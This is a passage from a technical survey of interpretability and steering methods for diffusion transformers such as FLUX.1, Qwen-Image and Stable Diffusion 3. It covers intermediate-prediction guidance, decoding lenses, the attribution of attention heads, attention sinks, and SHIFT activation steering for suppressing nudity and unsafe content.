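An intermediate prediction can be useful because it is worse than the final one. Skip-layer guidance steers away from what a damaged model would do, but computing the damaged prediction takes a further pass. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself*, get the weak prediction from the same pass by training a linear output head partway through the network. If D_i is the intermediate prediction and D_f the final one, generation uses

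D = D_i + w · (D_f − D_i)

This is the same extrapolation as in skip-layer guidance, here in the direction in which the later blocks were already moving the prediction. The position of the head mattered a great deal in SiT-B/2, a 12-block relative of SiT-XL/2:

| Head after block | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No extra head | 33.02 | – |
| 2 | 30.45 | 20.39 |
| 4 | 30.60 | 19.02 |
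| 6 | 34.15 | 25.04 |
| 8 | 38.05 | 34.05 |
| 10 | 36.37 | 35.58 |

Heads after blocks 2 and 4 improved the model even without guidance, while later heads made it worse. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a late head interferes with the training of the final output. Late heads also improve guidance less, probably because their predictions are already close to the final output.

The gain from early heads is evidence that depth changes the content of the prediction as well as its size. If D_i were just a scaled-down copy of the final velocity, the formula would only lengthen that velocity, which would be unlikely to lower the FID from 30.60 to 19.02. This evidence comes from a model trained with the extra head, so it doesn't show how an ordinary denoiser behaves.

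*No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) examined DiT and SiT models without such heads. It projected their states onto a few main directions and trained simple classifiers on them. The representations went from coarse to fine with depth and as the noise decreased. This fits gradual refinement, but a classifier can recognise that a state belongs to a dog picture long before the state contains the details of the dog's appearance.

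Other designs build in the gradual refinement. *Deeply Supervised Flow Based Generative Models* (Shin, Yang and Chen, 2025) divides a transformer into sections, trains each to produce features for the velocity, and inserts a small module between neighbouring sections to align those features. The model trained eight times faster on ImageNet with equivalent results.

*Distill to Loop* (Wang and An, 2026) goes further by training a student model to imitate Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The student keeps a few of the original blocks at each end and replaces the middle with a small group of blocks run repeatedly. After each loop it outputs a velocity, and its training target lies part of the way from its previous output to the original model's. With four equal loops, the target closes a quarter of the remaining gap, then a third, then half, then all of it. If the velocity before the first loop is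 −0.3 and the original model's is −1.5, the successive targets are −0.6, −0.9, −1.2 and −1.5. Because the targets are evenly spaced, the intermediate pictures should improve at a steady rate.

The student has about 37% of the original's parameters. With two loops, it uses about 58% of the original's computation and scores slightly higher on average across four measures of picture quality and prompt match. Wang and An also use the early loops for guidance. In a version that generates pictures in four denoising steps, this added about 8% more computation and raised the average from 88.2 to 99.2, where 100 is the score of the model it imitates. A transformer can evidently work by repeatedly refining a readable prediction, but FLUX.1's training did not require it to do so.

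### Decoding the encoders instead

Two better-known lenses also produce pictures from intermediate states, but those of a different network. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker and colleagues, 2024) examines the text encoder, which processes the prompt before generation begins. It takes the states after an intermediate encoder layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation, and passes the result to the image generator in place of the usual prompt encoding. These states include those of the padding tokens that fill unused places. The generator then runs all its denoising steps.

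The picture shows how the generator interprets a half-processed prompt. Leaving out the final normalisation makes the pictures incoherent. Toker and colleagues prefer this method to a learned map because it adds no information to the state, but the generator itself adds a great deal. It has learned to make complete pictures from incomplete descriptions, so if an early layer represents only "animal", the generator may still draw a detailed cat. The same experiment on FLUX.1's T5 text encoder would show how T5 builds up the meaning of a prompt, but it would not reveal anything about the denoiser's 57 blocks.

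*Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an image encoder, a version of CLIP with 48 blocks of 16 attention heads. The paper uses Kandinsky 2.2, which can turn the encoding of a picture back into a similar picture. Pictures decoded from the encoder's residual stream began to resemble the input at around layer 30, whereas in text encoders the method gives meaningful pictures from the first layer.

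Plain decoding failed when applied to the output of a single attention head. Many heads gave similar pictures that had little to do with the input or with the decoded stream. One likely reason is that a head's output is only a small part of a normal state, and the final normalisation scales it up to full length, including any irrelevant content. The same would happen in FLUX.1 if an experimenter passed one head's output through the depth lens.

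Their remedy, the Diffusion Steering Lens, compares two runs of the encoder, one on the real picture and one on random noise. If x is the head's output in the first run and x* its output in the second, the method replaces the head's output with

x_new = x* + α · (x − x*)

The method sets α to 100, so a head output that is 1.0 for noise and 1.2 for the picture becomes 1 + 100 × 0.2 = 21. All later heads and feed-forward parts keep their outputs from the noise run, so the change doesn't affect them. The decoded picture therefore reflects only what the head adds to the stream.

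Takatsuki and colleagues placed a flower over ordinary photographs and asked a vision-language model which heads' decoded pictures showed mainly a flower. Switching off those heads moved the encoder's output back towards the photograph without the flower. Choosing heads this way worked almost as well as choosing them by their measured effect, and better than choosing the same number of other heads at random. In another test, removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to have a larger effect, although some could be removed with little effect, probably because other heads compensated. The evidence comes from only eight photographs. They also warn that such strong amplification may alter the content, and that the generator may add artefacts.

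### Reading FLUX.1 in words

ConceptAttention, a method by Helbling and colleagues, turns the states of FLUX.1 into a labelled map instead of a picture. The user chooses words such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", and each becomes an extra token that passes through the double-stream blocks alongside the prompt. These tokens can attend to the image tokens but not vice versa, so adding them doesn't change the picture.

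ConceptAttention takes the dot product of each image token's attention output with that of each chosen word. If the token for a patch scores 6 for "dog", 2 for "grass" and 1 for "sky", the method labels the patch "dog". Repeating this for every patch gives an outline of each object.

Helbling and colleagues tested the outlines on standard segmentation datasets, where people have marked which pixels belong to the object. ConceptAttention was more accurate than the other methods they tested that need no training for the task, and more accurate than maps made from FLUX.1's own attention weights. The output vectors probably work better than the weights because a weight is only a measure of how strongly one token draws on another, while an output vector contains the information drawn. Two patches of the same dog can draw on different places and still end up with similar content.

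The method recovers a narrower kind of information than the depth lens would. It can locate the dog but can't show its breed or pose unless the user supplies words for them. It also assigns every patch one of the supplied words, so if the list contains only "dog" and "grass", a patch of sky will get one of those labels. However, its errors are easy to count because segmentation datasets include correct answers. A depth-lens picture from block 20 can't be checked this way, because nobody knows in advance what the model should have determined by that block.

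## Can single attention heads be credited with parts of the picture?

A block's attention output is a sum over its heads, so researchers can try to credit parts of the picture to single heads instead of whole blocks. FLUX.1 has 24 heads per block. For token i, head h computes

o_h(i) = Σ_j a_h(i, j) · v_h(j) · W_h

As before, a_h is the head's attention weight, v_h its value vector and W_h its output matrix, which here maps 128 numbers to 3,072. Code usually joins the 24 heads' vectors end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix, but splitting that matrix into 24 strips, one per head, gives the same sum. The gate scales this sum before the block adds it to the stream.

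### Choosing what to measure

In a language model, head attribution measures how much a head directly contributes to the score of one answer token. FLUX.1 instead outputs a velocity, which for a 1024 × 1024 picture has 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 numbers, and no single number represents the presence of a dog. A head's direct contribution to the velocity is a pattern over the whole grid at one denoising step, and the size of that contribution doesn't indicate what the pattern depicts.

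The experimenter can choose a single number instead, such as a detector's confidence that the finished picture contains a dog. But the head affects that number through all later blocks and steps, the autoencoder and the detector, so the number no longer splits into a simple sum. The experimenter has to change the head and generate the picture again. With 64 prompts, testing all 1,368 heads of FLUX.1 this way would take 87,552 pictures, 24 times as many as the vital-layer experiment.

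Even when a model produces an answer token, a single head may not be responsible for it. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes removing heads one at a time from models that answer questions about pictures. The effect was spread over many heads, so the researchers instead removed 75% of the heads at once to limit interactions between them.

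Researchers working on image models use four substitutes: they remove a head, replace its activity with activity from a run with another prompt, train a classifier (a probe) on its vectors, or score the pictures that result from disturbing it. *PatchLens* (2026) distinguishes reading a model's state, which shows what the model represents, from changing that state, which shows what the model uses. A probe only reads the state, so even a very accurate one can't show that a head affects the picture.

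### Heads in the same block differ

*DiTFastAttnV2* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined heads in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev to find attention computations that the models could skip. Within the same block, some heads spread each image token's attention over almost the whole picture, while others confined it to nearby tokens. Heads also differed in how much their output changed from one denoising step to the next.

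Their method therefore chooses separately for each head whether to compute attention in full, limit each image token's attention to nearby image tokens, or reuse the previous step's output. Heads limited in this way still compute all attention to and from the text. In FLUX.1-dev, the method removed 69% of the attention computation at 1024 × 1024 pixels, with almost no change in measures of human preference and prompt match. In Stable Diffusion 3, an earlier method that treated all heads in a block alike removed 32% and lowered the preference score from 0.293 to 0.284, while the new method removed 55% and scored 0.294.

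A block is evidently too coarse a unit for describing attention. But the pictures' details and backgrounds did change, and we can't tell what a head contributes to a picture of a dog just from knowing that it attends only to nearby tokens.

### Copying heads from another run

In their apple-and-banana experiment on Qwen-Image, Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values of selected heads from one run into another. Copying those of the about 18% of heads that attend least to the prompt's words was enough to produce a banana.

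When they started with the heads that attend most to those words, the picture drifted towards a portrait of a person, which is what the model draws for an empty prompt. The same experiment on FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo gave similar results.

The drift towards a portrait means that the prompt-reading heads have some effect on the picture. Replacing them can remove the apple, even though it can't produce the banana.

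The design also makes it hard to credit the heads, because the copied queries, keys and values include those of the image tokens, which in the banana run already contain information about a banana. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for language models. The experimenter copies only a head's output at chosen tokens, and compares the result with copying the same number of random heads and with copying from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens. Li and colleagues compare two opposite orders of heads, which shows that the choice of heads matters, but not whether a random 18% would also work.

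### Template tokens as a store of identity

If the prompt-reading heads don't carry the object, Li and colleagues suggest that the chat template does. Qwen-Image's text encoder is a language model built for conversation, so the software wraps each prompt in fixed markers and a few words. Five of these template tokens come after the prompt and enter the denoiser with it, including the marker that ends the user's message and the word "assistant".

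These template tokens are attention sinks, meaning they receive far more attention than their content seems to justify. On GenEval's short prompts, they received 76% of the attention from image tokens to text. On prompts averaging 82 tokens, their share fell to 29%, but each template token still received about seven times as much attention as a prompt token.

The template tokens contain little information about the prompt when they enter the denoiser. Li and colleagues averaged them over 100 prompts and used the average in 40 others. The median similarity to the original picture was 0.99, although a few pictures changed completely. The tokens become important inside the denoiser. When the team blocked them from attending to the image tokens, the apple disappeared within two blocks, but blocking them from attending to the prompt's words left it almost unchanged. The team concludes that the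 template tokens copy the object's identity from the image tokens in the second block, and that later blocks read it from the template tokens.

The model depends on the template tokens, but they don't hold the object's identity on their own. The team also copied only the template tokens' queries, keys and values from the banana run. The apple vanished, but no banana appeared, even when the team did this in every block. Copying only those of the prompt's words didn't produce a banana either. The researchers accept that the image tokens carry part of the identity.

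FLUX.1 can't work in quite this way because its T5 prompts have no chat template. FLUX.2 uses one, and its 33 template tokens received 92% of the image-to-text attention.

### Removing the heads that read the prompt

Li and colleagues used these results to speed up Qwen-Image. They silenced the heads that attend most to the prompt's words, but only during the last 80% of the denoising steps. Silencing 360 of the 1,440 heads saves 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of the computation in joint attention, which is a smaller share of the model's total computation.

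| Heads silenced | Attention computation saved | GenEval | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 76.1 | 9.56 |
| 216 that read the prompt most | 12% | 75.8 | 9.47 |
| 288 that read the prompt most | 16% | 75.5 | 9.29 |
| 288 that read the template most | 16% | 69.6 | 8.03 |
| 288 random heads | 16% | 51.3 | 4.86 |
| 360 that read the prompt most | 20% | 74.7 | 8.76 |

The comparison with random heads is strong evidence that the prompt-reading heads are unusually dispensable late in generation. It provides little evidence about the early steps, when those heads remain active and the model determines which objects appear.

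Removing random heads also does much more damage than removing the heads that read the template most, which is surprising if those template-reading heads mainly carry identity. One likely reason is that a random set includes heads whose attention stays almost entirely within the image. Silencing even a small fraction of those heads turned the picture into a mosaic of unrelated patches. GenEval can't detect a dog in such a picture, so a low score doesn't show that the removed heads represented the dog.

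### Does high attention mean a large effect?

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) found the token that received the most attention in each head of block 12 of Stable Diffusion 3 and blocked all attention to it, repeating this at each denoising step. Over 553 prompts, the CLIP measure of prompt match changed by −0.0005 (95% confidence interval −0.0017 to 0.0007). A model that answers questions about images detected no loss either.

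The pictures themselves changed considerably. In a smaller test that masked one token in all heads of the block, the perceptual distance from the original picture was 0.347 for the most-attended token and 0.053 for a random one. Highly attended tokens therefore affect which picture the model draws, even when they don't affect how well the picture matches the prompt.

Masking a random token is a weak control because it usually removes hundreds of times less attention than masking the top token. The top token receives about 10% of the attention in block 12, while the average token among 4,429 receives about 0.02%, so a larger effect from masking the top token is unsurprising. A fairer control would mask enough random tokens to remove the same amount of attention.

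In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found attention sinks in FLUX.1-dev at the eighth text position, the last text position and the bottom-left corner of the picture. For the 50 heads whose attention was most concentrated on one token, discouraging attention to their sinks lowered the average of four scores by 0.19%. Removing the heads lowered it by 4.19%, so they evidently do more than attend to sinks.

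The comparison of head rankings used only Z-Image, another diffusion transformer. Removing the 50 heads with the most concentrated attention reduced performance by 2.36%, compared with 1.84% for 50 random heads and 1.60% for the 50 with the least concentrated attention. Attention concentration is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter. One reason is that a large attention weight on a value vector near zero adds almost nothing to the head's output.

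### Reading a missing object from the keys

FLUX.1-dev sometimes leaves out an object that the prompt names. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) asked whether the text token for that object contains a sign that the object is missing. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and recorded the token's key vector in every head, block and denoising step. Two vision models checked each finished picture, and the team kept only the cases where the models agreed. They then trained a linear classifier for each head to tell from the key vector whether the object was present.

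In early blocks, the classifiers did little better than chance. In the middle blocks, the best head reached 91.0%, and 300 of the 1,368 heads exceeded 80%. This fits the design of joint attention, in which a text token can reflect the picture only after receiving information from the image tokens.

These figures come from the intermediate denoising steps. Early on, labels from the clean estimate agreed with labels from the finished picture only 41% of the time, because most objects had not appeared yet. At the intermediate steps, they agreed 96.5% of the time. The keys therefore mostly reflect what is already visible in the clean estimate, which predicts the outcome better than the best head does. In the example with the car and the book, the classifiers' outputs rose as each object took shape.

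The team then intervened on the 300 best heads during the first 15 of 30 steps. With θ as the direction from the average key of a present object to that of an absent one, they changed the key to

k ← k + α · σ · θ

where σ is the typical spread of keys along θ and α is 5. If σ is 0.4, the key moves by 2. The change makes the key look more like that of a missing object, and the model becomes more likely to draw the object.

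| Intervention on FLUX.1-dev | Two objects | Six objects | Average for two to six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Absent direction, best 300 heads | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Opposite direction, best 300 heads | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Random direction, best 300 heads | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Absent direction, 300 random heads | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Absent direction, worst 300 heads | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
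| Absent direction, all heads | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Both the direction and the choice of heads matter, although a random direction gives about 40% of the average gain. In a further test on 100 pictures with missing objects, changing the key of one missing object made it appear in 70% of cases, while changing the keys of objects already present made the missing object appear in 14%.

Baek and colleagues interpret the direction as a signal that an object is missing, which the model acts on. A simpler explanation is that the change may just increase attention to the word "book", since a word's key determines how strongly other tokens attend to it. Measuring attention to the word before and after the intervention would help separate the two explanations. Both are consistent with the method sometimes producing too many copies of an object.

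This is the best evidence from FLUX.1 that heads chosen for what they represent also affect what appears in the image. But the evidence is for a group of 300 heads, over a fifth of the network's total, and not for any single head.

### Choosing heads by their effect on the picture

*HeadRouter* (2024), an early editing method for multimodal transformers, assumed that different heads handle different kinds of meaning. Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, looked for such differences by disturbing one head at a time, mainly in Stable Diffusion 3. They replaced the head's attention map with the identity, so that each token attended only to itself, and steered generation away from the resulting prediction. Skip-layer guidance extrapolates in the same way, but skips whole blocks instead of disturbing one head.

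Guidance with different heads gave visibly different pictures. One head in block 11 slanted the scene, and others changed the lighting, shadows or colours. Using two heads together combined their effects.

The HeadHunter search method tries adding each candidate head to the set chosen so far, generates pictures, and keeps the heads that most improve a chosen score. Stable Diffusion 3 has 576 heads, so a first round with 20 prompt-and-seed pairs requires 11,520 pictures. Disturbing six of the selected heads worked about as well as, or better than, disturbing every head in the best block.

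No block contained more than 12% of the selected heads. Of the heads chosen for general quality, 2.9% were in block 16 or later, compared with 24.8% of those chosen for style. This agrees with the evidence from whole blocks that late layers matter more for appearance.

A search over hundreds of heads will pick some by luck, so the test on 50 new subjects is important. The heads chosen for style raised an aesthetic score from 5.37 to 5.92, compared with 5.71 for ordinary guidance of the same strength. The comparison doesn't include an equal number of randomly chosen heads, which would show how much the selection contributed.

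Some of the chosen heads produced only a blurry reddish picture when used alone, but added warm colours to a good picture when combined with others. Ranking the heads individually would have missed this effect, because it appears only in combination. Guidance also exaggerates whatever a head does, so a head that visibly darkens the picture under guidance may have little influence in ordinary generation.

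### A circuit for spatial relations

The clearest case for crediting single heads comes from small models. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained transformers from scratch to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The largest had 12 layers of 12 heads and used cross-attention. In one version, each word entered as a fixed random vector with a position marker, so the text encoder couldn't help interpret the prompt.

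Two heads in this version worked in sequence. A head in layer 2 matched the relation word to positions on the canvas, so that "above" gave a gradient strongest at the top. Its output tagged the places where the first object should go. A head in layer 4 then linked the tagged places to the word for the shape. Blocking the layer 2 head's attention to relation words cut spatial-relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Blocking the layer 4 head's attention to object words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Blocking other heads in the same way had little effect.

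The team also tested the link between the heads. They added the layer 2 head's output to the position codes and fed the result to the layer 4 head, which then attended to "square" from the tagged positions. Without the tag, this pattern was weak. This test is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy because it shows what one head passes to another.

The circuit was different with T5, the text encoder that FLUX.1 also uses. T5 mixes information between words, so its vector for the second shape word already contained the spatial relation. Masking the relation word had little effect, while masking the second shape word lowered accuracy by 50%. The T5 model was also more sensitive to wording. Adding "the" before the second object cut its accuracy on relations from 81% to 50%, while the version with random vectors stayed at about 85%.

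Searching FLUX.1 for heads that attend to the word "above" could miss the heads that place objects. Wang and colleagues found a few candidate heads in PixArt-Sigma, a larger pretrained model, but PixArt-Sigma drew only eight of 30 object pairs with meaningful accuracy.

### Do heads keep their roles?

Some properties of attention heads are very stable across prompts. Li, Yang and colleagues measured how strongly each FLUX.1 head concentrates its attention on one token, and found a correlation of 0.988 between short and long prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that local attention patterns between image tokens also stay much the same, while attention involving text varies with the prompt.

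Part of this stability may come from how heads encode position. *Chimera* (2026) reports that FLUX.2 heads with local attention rely on fast-rotating position codes, typically about 0.25 radians per token. Heads that attend to distant tokens use codes that rotate about 20 times more slowly, and half of their signal is in channels that don't rotate. The rotation speeds don't change with the prompt, but how much a head relies on each speed depends on its queries and keys, which can change with the prompt.

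What a head attends to and how it affects the picture can still change with the prompt. The main attention sink varied widely between prompts for only 6.8% of FLUX.1's heads when the prompts were short, but for 92.2% when they were long. Ahn and colleagues found that some style heads work even with an empty prompt, while others need a prompt that names the style.

The roles of heads also change during generation. In the small models with random word vectors, the relation head is active from the first step, while the shape head matters most from about the fourth to the eighth. In FLUX.1, the main sinks mostly stay in place between neighbouring steps but drift over longer stretches. Removing a head at every step therefore averages its effect over periods when it does different things or very little.

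## Does adding a vector change the picture as intended?

Additive steering adds a concept's direction to the residual stream or subtracts it. The experimenter doesn't need to know which block or head produces the concept. The most detailed test on FLUX.1 is SHIFT, which Konovalova and colleagues developed mainly to suppress unwanted content such as nudity without changing the model's weights.

### How SHIFT builds and applies its vectors

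The main procedure has five steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". Objects and styles take 20 pairs each. Nudity takes 135, which combine 15 descriptions of people with nine contexts. These follow CASteer, an earlier steering method for models with cross-attention.
2. Run both prompts of each pair from the same noise, and record the text states after each of the 19 double-stream blocks at the first denoising step.
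3. Subtract the neutral state from the concept state, average over the pairs, and scale the result to length 1. Do this separately for each of the 512 text positions, so that every block has 512 directions.
4. During generation, multiply each direction by a strength α and subtract it from the text state after the block. To introduce the concept, add it instead.
5. Scale each changed state back to the length it had before.

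Because of the last step, SHIFT rotates the text states without changing their length. If a state has length 100 and the direction is perpendicular to it, a strength of 30 rotates the state by 17 degrees.

A second vector changes the CLIP summary, which would otherwise still carry the concept to every block. This vector is the difference between the CLIP summaries of prompts with and without the concept.

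The strength for the text states is

α = γ · η · c

where γ is a base strength that the experimenter sets. The relevance gate c is the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of the prompt and of the concept's name, and the method keeps it between 0 and 0.15. The factor η comes from a linear classifier at each block, which estimates the probability p that the concept is present in the text states. It equals 1/(1 − p) − 1, up to a maximum of 20. With γ = 250, c = 0.04 and p = 0.5, η is 1 and the strength is 10. If p rises to 0.8, η is 4 and the strength is 40. If the prompt has nothing to do with the concept, c is close to 0 and the text states hardly change.

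### Why the vector goes in after the block

An experimenter could steer either the update that a block adds to the text stream or the resulting state. A short derivation favours steering the state. Let X⁻ and X⁺ be the text states that enter a block under the neutral and concept prompts, and let R⁻ and R⁺ be the block's corresponding updates. To introduce the concept, steering should turn the neutral output X⁻ + R⁻ into the concept output X⁺ + R⁺.

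Steering only the update adds the difference between the two updates:

X⁻ + R⁻ + (R⁺ − R⁻) = X⁻ + R⁺

This falls short of the target by X⁺ − X⁻, the difference that existed before the block. Steering the state after the block adds the whole difference:

(X⁻ + R⁻) + [(X⁺ + R⁺) − (X⁻ + R⁻)] = X⁺ + R⁺

Suppose the entering states are 2 and 5 at some coordinate and the updates are 1 and 3, so the resulting states are 3 and 8. The goal is to move the first result to 8. Steering the update changes it from 1 to 3 and gives 2 + 3 = 5, which is 3 too low. Steering the resulting state adds the difference between the two results and gives 3 + 5 = 8.

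The result is exact only if the difference comes from the same pair of prompts. If two pairs have differences of 4 and 8, their mean of 6 is off by 2 for each. SHIFT also discards the length of the difference and uses a separately set strength, so its result wouldn't be exact even with a single pair.

The derivation covers one block, but SHIFT steers 19 in a row. If steering after block 0 reached the target, block 1 would already receive the concept state, and adding the full difference again after block 1 would overshoot. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring each block's difference with the earlier blocks already steered. SHIFT measures its differences in unsteered runs, so its base strength has to compensate for the repeated additions.

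Konovalova and colleagues compared steering after the block, the site they chose, with steering the text output of joint attention. The results favour the later site, but they don't test the derivation directly because the attention output is only part of a block's update. When both versions suppressed the cartoon dog Snoopy about equally well, steering after the block changed other subjects less. The FID between steered and unsteered pictures was 40 instead of 74 for Pikachu, and 37 instead of 56 for dogs. The later site also did better for nudity, but the size of the advantage is unclear because the paper reports two different FIDs for attention steering, 33.9 and 68.7, with identical detection counts.

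### How much does SHIFT remove?

The main test used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, and NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. On FLUX.1 schnell, detections fell from 612 to 105, while the best competing method left 342. On 5,000 ordinary COCO captions, the CLIP score barely fell, from 31.59 to 31.50, and FID rose from 31.63 to 31.91. On FLUX.1-dev, detections fell from 605 to 152, a narrower lead over UCE, which edits the weights directly and left 173.

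The totals need some care because, on schnell, 412 of the 612 original detections belong to a group that includes feet, armpits and bellies as well as buttocks. Detections of female breasts and genitals fell from 190 to 22, which is stronger evidence than the total. The corresponding male group was too small to judge, with 10 detections before and 12 after. A count also falls if the picture contains fewer people, and the researchers report that steering could erase the person when they removed the upper limit on the relevance gate.

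SHIFT also works on prompts that don't mention the target concept explicitly. Only 72 of the I2P prompts refer explicitly to nudity, and on FLUX.1-dev the method removed an estimated 73% of detections on the others. The Snoopy vector also worked on prompts such as "the Peanuts dog". The team did not test prompts optimised to bypass the steering.

For Snoopy, the CLIP score between prompt and picture fell from 28.01 to 14.38, while the scores for five other subjects fell by at most 1.26. The score compares the picture with the whole prompt, so it doesn't measure how much of the original scene survived. In the style test, the share of pictures in which GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style fell from 80% to 20%, while its accuracy on other painters fell only from 85% to 81%. For the illustrator Kelly McKernan, recognition fell from 88% to 30%, but accuracy on other modern artists also fell, from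 86% to 75%.

The researchers also tried to remove seven kinds of unsafe content at once, including violence, hate and self-harm. The share of pictures flagged by automatic detectors fell from 40.6% to 14.0%. The directions for the seven categories are nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89, so the combined intervention acts largely along one direction. That direction might represent unsafe content in general, but the similarity might also come partly from the prompts, since every category uses the same 135 base prompts and appends its name in the same way. Appending a harmless word such as "sunny" would be a useful comparison.

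### How much work do the other components do?

The vectors on the text tokens cause most of the drop in the Snoopy score. The vector on the CLIP summary alone lowered the score from 28.01 to 26.51, about a sixth of the total drop. Adding the token vectors at a moderate strength lowered it to 18.74.

The relevance gate mainly protects unrelated prompts:

| Steering on FLUX.1 schnell | Nudity detections | FID on ordinary captions | CLIP score |
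|---|---|---|---|
| None | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| With the gate, γ = 250 | 105 | 31.91 | 31.50 |
| Without the gate, γ = 30 | 85 | 32.3 | 31.18 |
| Without the gate, γ = 35 | 52 | 32.5 | 30.84 |

The base strengths with and without the gate are not comparable, because the gate multiplies γ by at most 0.15. Suppression clearly works without the gate, with a small loss in quality. With the gate, the token vectors stay off for 44% to 77% of ordinary captions, depending on the unsafe category. The nearly unchanged FID therefore partly reflects pictures that received little or no steering, and is weaker evidence of what the vectors do when they are active.

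The classifier was tested only with attention steering. Adding it at the same base strength lowered nudity detections from 230 to 122 and slightly improved FID. Since the classifier can multiply the strength by up to 20 or cut it to almost nothing, part of this gain may come from a different average strength. But a uniformly stronger intervention would normally worsen FID, so the classifier probably also directs the steering to the right prompts and blocks.

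### One vector for every step and for both models

SHIFT measures its directions at the first denoising step and uses them at all the others. Measuring new directions at each step gave the same Snoopy score, 18.7. Konovalova and colleagues call this temporal invariance, but their other measurements suggest a different explanation.

On schnell, which takes four steps, steering the text tokens only in the first two steps gave a score of 18.8. Steering them only in the last two gave 26.5, the same score as the CLIP vector alone, so the later token vectors did almost nothing. The directions do change between steps, and even between the first two their cosine similarity is only 0.26 at the worst block. A single vector seems to be enough mainly because the text stream has little effect by the time the direction has changed.

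The effect of steering also depends on block depth. Steering only blocks 0 to 6 lowered the Snoopy score to 21.7, while steering only blocks 12 to 18 lowered it to 26.2, barely below the result for the CLIP vector alone. This fits the evidence that early blocks add much of the prompt's content to the image, though a change in an early block also has more later blocks to spread through.

Vectors from schnell also work on FLUX.1-dev, where they left 156 nudity detections, compared with 152 for dev's own vectors. The two models' nudity directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.71 across blocks, while the similarity with a different concept is 0.25. Both models learned from FLUX.1 pro and have the same architecture, so this doesn't show that a vector would transfer to an unrelated model. The SHIFT method also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with new vectors, reducing nudity detections from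 267 to 29.

### Does averaging find the best direction?

A direction can also be found with a classifier instead of a mean difference. Zaleska and colleagues train a logistic-regression classifier for each layer and denoising step and use the direction that best separates the two groups of states. The SHIFT experiments suggest that a classifier's direction can be worse for steering than mean differences. With attention steering, separate mean differences for each text position lowered the Snoopy score from 28.3 to 15.9, while averaging the differences over positions lowered it to 22.8 and using the classifier's direction lowered it to 23.9.

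A direction that distinguishes two states well can still work poorly for changing one into the other. Suppose a concept raises one channel by 10 and another by 1, but the first channel also varies widely for other reasons, while the second hardly varies otherwise. A classifier gives more weight to the second channel because it is more reliable. Adding the classifier's direction then barely changes the first channel, even though the concept affects that channel most.

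Adding a mean difference can also fail to change the picture as intended. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied image models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning, which rewards pictures that score well on some measure. They tried to reproduce each improvement by adding vectors to the outputs of the original model's blocks. They used the same vector for every prompt and every token in a stream, but the vectors could differ between blocks and between early and late steps.

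The team computed some vectors as the average difference between the improved model's states and the original's, and trained others until the steered model's velocity matched the improved model's. The table gives the share of the improvement that each kind of vector recovered.

| Model and measure | Mean difference | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, human preference (PickScore) | 65% | 90% |
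| FLUX.1-dev, human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, human preference (PickScore) | 61% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, written text | 22% | 94% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 12% | 96% |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the mean difference for PickScore pointed in nearly the right direction but was too short. Lengthening it raised the gain from 0.95 to 1.23, compared with 1.42 for the trained vectors. For written text, the mean difference pointed in the wrong direction. When Meral and colleagues removed the trained vectors' component along the mean difference, 96% of the vectors' gain remained.

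These averages compare two models on the same prompts, whereas SHIFT compares two prompts on the same model, so SHIFT's directions may not be as poor. But the result shows that a weak effect from a mean difference is poor evidence that no constant vector would work. Researchers can also learn directions with sparse autoencoders.

### How one vector can have different effects

It may seem odd that a vector that contains no information about the prompt can help a model write whatever words the prompt asks for. Meral and colleagues explain this through joint attention. Suppose an image token gives a share m of its attention to the text, and steering moves every text key by the same vector δ. If the rest stays fixed, the new share m′ satisfies

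m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q · δ / √d)

where q is the image token's query and d is the size of the head. Take two image tokens that each give 20% of their attention to the text. If the exponential factor is 4 for one of them, its share rises to 50%. If the factor is 0.5 for the other, its share falls to 11%. The same vector has opposite effects because the queries differ. In pure cross-attention, where image tokens attend only to text, moving every key equally would cancel out.

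The team tested this route on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When image tokens attended to the text keys and values of the unsteered model, the vectors kept only 20.5% of their gain in written text and 10.5% of their gain in PickScore. This supports steering the text stream, as SHIFT does, but vectors trained for the image stream alone still recovered 91% of the first gain and 85% of the second.

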